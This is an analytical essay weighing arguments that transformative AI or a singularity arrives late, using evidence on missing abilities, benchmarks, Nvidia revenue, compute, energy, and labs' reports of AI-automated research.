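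Some of these abilities may not be necessary. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical occupations, and an AI scientist could direct people to do its laboratory work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do. He expects developers to compensate with far more practice and data, since once a model has learned a skill, they can deploy many copies of it.

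### Who makes the argument, and what dates they give

Of five people often associated with the argument, only one clearly puts most of his probability on a late arrival.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. He thinks AI needs a "world model" so that it can predict the consequences of its actions and plan. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But in 2024 he said that getting his alternative to work might take years, if not a decade. On that estimate, it would work well before 2046.

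The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He still holds this view, and the newspaper Expansión reports that in September he disputed that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is AGI. His public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, so he could win it even if AGI arrives in the early 2030s.

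Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this estimate "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. He was thinking of AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks with tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about the interview, quotes him as saying that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire, and that agents couldn't yet do such work.

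Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents that write code. Rob Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that Karpathy went from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" within two months. In March he said that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026). He still saw weaknesses, including, according to The Decoder, that agents build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask for clarification when they should. In May he joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on the first stage of training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He didn't give a new date for AGI when he changed his mind about coding, but even his earlier estimate was about 2035.

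In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasons that this would be a waste of money if models could soon learn such skills by themselves, so the spending suggests that AGI isn't imminent. But a company might reasonably pay for those skills anyway if they earn money now or help its researchers find a better way for models to learn. Patel expects AGI within the next decade or two.

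The exception is Tsvi Benson-Tilles, a researcher working to reduce existential risk. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argues that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. By AGI he means a system that can work out how to work things out, and so can affect the world as profoundly as humanity has. He thinks this requires a mind that keeps forming new concepts, whereas LLMs mostly reuse concepts already in their data. He also warns against assuming that one more ingredient will be enough. For instance, programs have mastered chess by playing against themselves, but nobody knows how to reproduce the much richer self-teaching in children's play. He has put the chance of AGI by 2045 at about 20%, but stresses that his numbers are very rough.

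TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that in a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey accompanied a panel of 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The Decoder reports that the panel found AI systems weak at long-term planning, unable to learn continuously and without a structured memory of past events. But AI companies also keep adding techniques, such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect the companies to build AGI soon.

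In its October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers more directly whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech.ro reports that 52.4% said yes, 19.4% said that present methods are enough and 26.2% said that they might be. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The 52.4% and the 66% add up to more than 100%, so at least 18.4% of the sample, or 19 people, belong to both groups. Most of them presumably think that a breakthrough is necessary and will come within five years.

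### Whether present methods are supplying the abilities

ARC-AGI-3 is the test most relevant to learning from few examples. It puts a player into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

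Astra also scored 99.9%, but on a different harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features had tripled its results. At least on these games, then, ordinary engineering to improve memory could make up for much of what looked like a missing ability.

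With the second harness, Astra also took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLM-based systems can't learn quickly in a new setting, but the games are a narrow setting. They have fixed rules and definite endings, and none tests whether a model understands a company better after working there for six months.

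METR measures how well models handle longer work with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

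An employer usually needs more than 50% success. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its horizon was nearly five hours at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of why horizons shrink, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then:

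0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which is worse than the model predicts.

But if both horizons are growing exponentially, a tenfold gap delays reliable work by only a year or so. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months, and a seventyfold increase takes a little over two years.

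That calculation assumes that progress on METR's fairly tidy tasks carries over to messier jobs. Naam found much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Wiblin considers this gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

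AI agents have done worst at original judgement in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on each question, with $3,000 in model credit, time on specialised chips and full web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

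The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of 11 collaborators polled beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Neither agent used even half of its credit. When AI reviewers found serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a human author would be unlikely to overlook.

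Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. The result is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 lacked research judgement. It is weaker evidence that present methods can't produce that judgement, partly because stronger models, including Astra, have since appeared.

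Kirgis and colleagues also describe how training might improve that judgement. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

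### How long missing ideas take to find

Some ideas in AI have taken decades to develop and others only a few years. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, but an effective way to train networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986. Networks suited to recognising images were working by 1989 and became the dominant method in 2012, once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Patel notes that it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason through checkable problems. He cites this as evidence that even simple ideas are slow to work out, but two years is very short compared with the twenty that the argument requires.

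This history omits ideas that nobody has found yet, so it makes the typical search look too short. One missing idea is a way for AI systems to learn on the job. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network trained on something new could abruptly lose what it had learned before. In the 37 years since, researchers have found partial remedies for this "catastrophic forgetting" but no general solution. But few companies had much reason to spend heavily on the problem until LLMs became good enough to be worth teaching.

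A formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much longer a search will take. Epoch AI explains how to apply it to AGI: begin as if you had already seen one success and one failure, then add the real record. Suppose each year since 1956, when the field got its name, counts as one failed attempt to find the missing ideas. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72, or about 1.4%. The chance of failing for another 20 years is:

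(71/72) × (72/73) × … × (90/91) = 71/91 ≈ 78%

That is close to Benson-Tilles's estimate, and it strongly favours a late arrival. But it gives a year with a handful of researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. If we count research effort instead of years, the chance that the ideas are still missing halves each time the total effort to date doubles. If that total doubles every ten years, as it would if annual effort grew by about 7% a year, it will quadruple by 2046, and the chance that the ideas are still missing will fall to 25%.

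Benson-Tilles objects that the relevant kind of effort has grown much more slowly. He thinks most new AI researchers extend existing methods and few do original thinking about what intelligence is. Important insights may also depend on earlier ones, in which case ten times as many researchers wouldn't produce them ten times as fast.

AI could also shorten the search. If the missing ideas would otherwise take 40 years, a lasting doubling of speed, such as METR estimated for Anthropic, would reduce that to 20. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, give about 31 and 13 years. An *AI 2027* co-author expects a much larger effect, arguing in a reply to Patel that once AI can write code better than people, research will accelerate so much that ideas Patel expects in 2032 will arrive within the year.

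The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a reason to expect less, because the agents sped up engineering but did not supply judgement. Benson-Tilles compares research to a program that spends half its running time on one part and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the largest part from 50% to 1% of the original running time nearly doubles the program's speed. Making that part another ten times faster barely helps, because the other two parts still take just as long.

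Suppose there is an even chance that transformative AI needs a breakthrough, roughly in line with the Cybernews answers. Counting calendar years, a needed breakthrough has a 78% chance of still being missing in 2046, so the missing-abilities argument supports a 39% chance that transformative AI arrives after that. Counting research effort instead gives about 13%. The lower figure is more plausible because companies now employ many people to look for these ideas, while the calendar method counts 2026 the same as 1956.

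## The argument from money, chips and energy

Even if AI companies already have the methods they need for AGI, they might not be able to buy enough computing power to build it soon. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home, would be fully automated in about 20 years. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen within ten. His argument relies on trends in revenue and computing power, which we can now check against a year and a half of new data.

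### The revenue threshold

Erdil tracks Nvidia's revenue to gauge how close AI is to doing every remote job, because no benchmark measures this. He chose Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to both AI laboratories and large technology companies. He then estimates how high its revenue would be if AI did all remote work.

In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. Erdil calculates that these jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Most countries have a smaller share of remote jobs than the US, so Erdil lowers the figure to $20 trillion.

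Nvidia's annualised revenue (one quarter's revenue times four) would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept doubling about once a year. But since early 2023 its growth had been closer to linear, at about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

Erdil considered an exponential projection of revenue too fast and a linear one too slow. In linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. He assumed that the rate would instead fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes about 1.4 years and the third about two, so seven doublings take 26 years.

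His precedent is the dot-com boom. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. By 2025 it was below $10 trillion, so it had doubled fewer than four more times in 25 years, even before adjusting for inflation.

Erdil says the exact 30% figure doesn't matter because any slowdown would stretch the wait to decades, but that claim is too strong. Seven doublings would take about ten years if the growth rate fell by 10% with each doubling, and about fifteen if it fell by 20%. The dot-com boom shows that growth can slow abruptly, but we can't predict from it how much AI revenue growth will slow or when.

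### Nvidia's revenue in 2026

Nvidia's revenue was still close to Erdil's straight line in October 2025. On that line, annualized revenue rises by $20 billion each quarter from the start of 2023, reaching $220 billion after eleven quarters. Nvidia reported $57.0 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, or $228 billion a year.

Revenue then grew much faster. In the quarter to July 2026 it reached $96.2 billion, or about $385 billion a year, compared with about $290 billion on Erdil's line. In the quarter to October it was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion a year, about 50% above the line. Annualised revenue rose by $235 billion in the year to October, almost three times the $80 billion that the line adds each year.

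The table applies each growth rule again, starting from October 2026. It also includes a lower threshold of $2 trillion, because Erdil's $20 trillion is based on today's wages. If AI did every remote job for a tenth of the present cost, customers would pay about $2 trillion, and Nvidia would receive only part of that.

| Growth in Nvidia's revenue | Passes $2 trillion | Passes $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
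| Doubles every year | 2028 | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 2029 | 2040 |
| Adds $235 billion a year, as in the past year | 2033 | about 2110 |
| Adds $80 billion a year, as on Erdil's line | 2046 | about 2270 |

When Erdil wrote, the slowing curve reached $20 trillion around 2051. It now gets there in 2040, because the slowdown starts from a higher level. Forecasts of this kind therefore depend heavily on when the slowdown begins. In the year to October 2026 growth sped up instead, and revenue slightly more than doubled.

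A slowdown may begin soon, though. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The latest growth rate was 103%, and a 30% fall from that would give 72%, so Nvidia's forecast is close to Erdil's slowing curve. The company has already raised the forecast once, from 70%, and it plans to raise prices, which would make revenue grow faster than computing power.

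The rise in Nvidia's revenue is good evidence that investors will pay for more computing power, but much weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing remote workers. A commenter on the copy of Erdil's essay that Sharmake posted to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that chip sales measure the resources going into AI, not what AI produces. In 2026 companies bought chips partly because they expected future demand, so even revenue of $20 trillion wouldn't prove that AI had automated anything.

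### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's other estimate compares computers with brains. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people whose remote jobs it takes over. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he puts their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in tasks that require an agent to act, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. A natural estimate of when AI work will overtake human work is therefore the date when AI systems together perform more operations per second than all human brains.

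By 2045, Erdil expects a dollar spent on chips to buy 3×10²⁰ operations. He also assumes that the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing for AI:

3×10²⁰ × 10¹³ = 3×10³³ operations a year

3×10³³ ÷ 3.15×10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second

At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵. AI would therefore have some ten times the computing power of humanity.

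Both the spending and the brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the world spent only $1 trillion a year, AI would roughly match all human brains in 2045 instead of exceeding them tenfold. Using Kurzweil's estimate for all living brains, 10²⁶, which is ten times Erdil's, has the same effect. If the operations a dollar buys increase by 40% a year, each factor of ten moves the date by about seven years. The crossover comes around 2038 with Erdil's own figures, around 2045 with either change, and around 2052 with both.

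Another estimate starts from the chips that already exist. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents*. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was about 1.5×10²² operations a second, roughly one five-hundredth of Erdil's figure for humanity. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The next table shows when the total would match all human brains if it grew at that rate or by only 40% a year.

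| Operations per second in one brain | Computing power grows 2.5 times a year | Computing power grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2030 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁵ (Erdil) | 2032 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2035 | 2051 |

The growth rate matters at least as much as the brain figure. None of these years is a forecast of AGI, because the world could have enough hardware without knowing how to program it. Erdil also accepts that AI software might be more or less efficient than a brain.

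He does have evidence that today's AI isn't vastly more productive than people. In April 2025, he estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved greatly. Revenue per chip still doesn't seem to have risen. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning over $100 billion a year, or less than $7,000 for each of the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January. The comparison is rough because it leaves out other companies' AI revenue and chips sold since January.

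### Limits on money, power and memory chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. Galileo Research's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) had put the year's total at $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025.

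Spending can't grow at that rate for long. After nine more years it would be:

$725 billion × 1.77⁹ ≈ $124 trillion

Erdil's shares for wages and US output imply world output of about $107 trillion a year. The four companies' spending would reach $7 trillion by 2030, or nearly 7% of that. Growth in their spending must therefore slow within several years unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37%.

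The companies already invest nearly all the cash their operations bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion, according to a report on a Turkish finance site, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* Their investment had grown by 93% in a year, while their cash from operations had grown by 24%. If investment keeps growing faster than cash, the companies will have to draw down their reserves, borrow or sell shares.

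They can still do so on a huge scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). But investors are getting nervous. Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

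Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so computing power can grow by 40% a year without new power stations, once companies replace their old chips. But computing power is growing 2.5 times a year, which raises demand for electricity about 1.8 times a year. The stock of AI chips in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, so at that rate AI would need about 180 by the end of 2030. The property firm JLL expects the world's data centres, including non-AI ones, to have a total capacity of about 200 gigawatts by then, according to a Galileo Research memo. The memo also reports waits of more than 160 weeks for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to a data centre.

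AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. Nvidia still can't meet demand, and it may pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand. These contracts show that memory is scarce and that the industry is spending heavily to increase supply.

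Shortages like these usually delay growth rather than end it. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, but its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that existing trends in investment, chips and energy could all continue until 2030. It named nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible reasons the trends might not continue.

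### What slower growth would do to progress

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors will probably want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

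Some builders have been much quicker. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. OpenAI has also grown faster than the 2.2 times a year that Epoch AI used as its starting point. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown would delay AI's abilities. In their model, a system's time horizon, *Y*, depends on the computing power used to train it, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*:

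*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing power, *E*. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to:

*A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so progress in algorithms slows whenever growth in computing power does. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that if computing power grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast.

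They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would get there seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays of four to seven years matter a great deal to planners, but they wouldn't push an arrival from the early 2030s past 2046. That would happen only if AGI required a time horizon far longer than one month.

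The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in computing power but share algorithms. Time horizons rose with computing power roughly as predicted, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

More recent data fit the rule less well. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but newer estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Over the same period, growth in new computing capacity did not speed up and was well below its 2023 pace of about six times a year. Something other than computing power must have helped. One candidate is training models to act as agents, which companies had already begun when METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR thought this training might speed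 up progress only until companies had made the easiest gains.

If more computing power brings AGI closer, slower growth in computing power makes AGI less likely to arrive in any given year. This is why some people expect AGI either soon or much later. Another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that chip factories have been able to supply AI companies so quickly because they switched capacity from other customers, which they can't do forever. The commenter expects the trend to end between 2027 and 2033, after which AGI would become quite a bit less likely to arrive soon.

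For example, suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power has a 20% chance of being enough for AGI, if earlier increases weren't enough. As long as computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, and the hazard rate is about 8.5% a year. If growth slowed to 40% a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years, and the hazard rate would fall to 3.2% a year.

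If the slowdown came at the end of 2030, AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving before 2031, a 27% chance between 2031 and 2045, and a 43% chance of arriving after 2045 or never. Without a slowdown, that last chance would be 19%. Even with the slowdown, it would be 14% if the starting assumption were instead that each tenfold increase had a 40% chance of being enough.

### Rising revenue and cheaper algorithms

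People who expect AGI sooner reply that revenue from AI could fund its growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Companies can sustain this growth for a while if customers pay for the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of a little over $100 billion is about a seventh of what the four largest investors spend. If that revenue doubled every year from July 2026, it would pass $1 trillion in late 2029. It is uncertain whether investors will cover the difference until then. Erdil agrees that revenue could eventually feed back into investment and make the whole economy grow explosively, but he expects this only after AI has automated much of the economy. The reply requires only that partial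 automation earn enough to pay for the next round of chips.

That would postpone the slowdown. If computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year until the end of 2035 instead of 2030, the chance of a late arrival or no arrival would fall from 43% to 32% in the worked example.

Better algorithms could also make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But these figures describe how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, and companies might still need much more computing power to create new ones. Erdil argues that researchers need large experiments to discover most important improvements, and that many of those improvements work only in large models. This is one reason he doubts that software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. But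 Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power won't prevent one.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make computing power go about 3.5 times further each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate after a slowdown in chips at the end of 2030, the hazard rate in the worked example would fall only to about 6.3%, and the chance of a late arrival or none would be 26%. If algorithms slowed in step with chips, as their model predicts, that chance would stay at 43%. The recent growth in time horizons suggests that progress in algorithms depends less on chips than the model implies, which favours a figure below 43%. But computing power has grown quickly throughout the period we can measure, so we don't yet know how well researchers would improve algorithms without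 that growth.

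## The argument that capable AI would change the world slowly

A singularity could be decades away even if AGI comes soon, because the world might change slowly afterwards. If AGI came in 2030, the singularity would count as late only if it began at least 16 years later.

Change could be slow because AI that automates AI research takes a long time to produce much better AI, or because much better AI takes a long time to transform the economy. Either delay could occur without the other. A company could build superintelligence while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before, and ordinary AGI could transform the economy without improving itself.

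### How a software-only singularity would work

People who expect very fast change often base their argument on a software-only singularity, in which better algorithms drive an intelligence explosion without much more hardware. It would start once AI systems could do the whole job of an AI researcher. If those systems made AI software twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce would look for the next improvement. But that improvement would probably be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

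The outcome depends on a number usually written *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, so progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

In the formula that Whitfill and colleagues use for progress in algorithms, *r* is λ divided by β. In a software-only singularity, the research workforce grows in proportion to the efficiency of algorithms, *A*. If twice as many researchers also get twice as much done, so that λ is 1, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to:

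*A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

The table shows what this means if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| *r* | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 years |

If the first doubling took six months, every figure would halve. The loop also couldn't run forever, since there must be some limit to how much a chip can do.

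These figures don't account for the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. In a software-only singularity, the hardware stays roughly fixed. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research. Doubling both would double the effective effort, but doubling the thinking alone would raise it by only about 41%. An *r* of 1.2 would then fall to 0.6, and ten doublings would take 35 years instead of six. A software-only singularity therefore requires *r* to stay above 1 after this adjustment.

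### The dispute over fixed hardware

Erdil thinks a software-only singularity is unlikely, arguing that real AI research is much messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. People who expect such a singularity usually assume that AI will master AI research well before most other remote jobs, because it already writes code well. If Erdil is right, the loop of AI improving AI wouldn't start until AI was ready to take over much of the economy anyway.

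His point about the need for large experiments applies here too. If AI increased the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude while computing power barely grew, researchers would have far more ideas than they could test. He also expects a shortage of data.

Erdil doesn't rule the loop out. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He thought that if his arguments against a software-only singularity failed, one would be about as likely as not. The 10% therefore implies that he gave his arguments roughly an 80% chance of holding, which is high for arguments he called "not very strong".

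Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought made the opposing case in March 2025. They think the historical data on research effort and software progress suggest that *r* is probably above 1. They also think AI researchers could get more out of the same hardware, for instance by testing ideas in small models and stopping unpromising experiments early. Davidson adds that frontier training runs have grown about as fast as companies' computing power. Companies therefore can't run many more experiments at frontier scale than they used to, yet their algorithms have kept improving.

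In a follow-up that August, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that once AI fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of this at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%.

The estimated range for *r* includes values at which the feedback loop fades quickly and values at which it keeps accelerating. More historical data may not narrow this range much, because computing power has grown throughout the history of modern AI, so nobody has yet observed what a very large research workforce can do when its hardware stops growing.

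### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic rates each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other company figures, including Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of November.

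By OpenAI's count, its research agents ran for fewer total hours than its human researchers worked before June 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, and by November the figure was 5.7. The median researcher's use of agents was modest at the start of the year but exceeded $600 worth of computing a day by August.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). Its next goal is to build an AI researcher that can set its own research questions, which it hopes to do by March 2028.

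All of these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity. A day of agent time may produce much less or much more than a day of human work, and a program can grow longer without becoming more useful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Benchmarks of AI research aren't an easy substitute for staff surveys. METR (2026) noted in July that benchmark problems often don't resemble frontier research, so agents might solve textbook exercises without being able to improve a highly optimised algorithm.

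Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure that may reveal more than the others about actual research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies AI coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would only let the researcher produce twice as much code. The eightfold rise suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, for example by letting researchers test more ideas and deliberate less over each one.

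Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A reader of his note describes a different outcome at his own workplace, where AI lets people test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's AI development has roughly doubled. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Tom Cunningham and three co-authors found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores.

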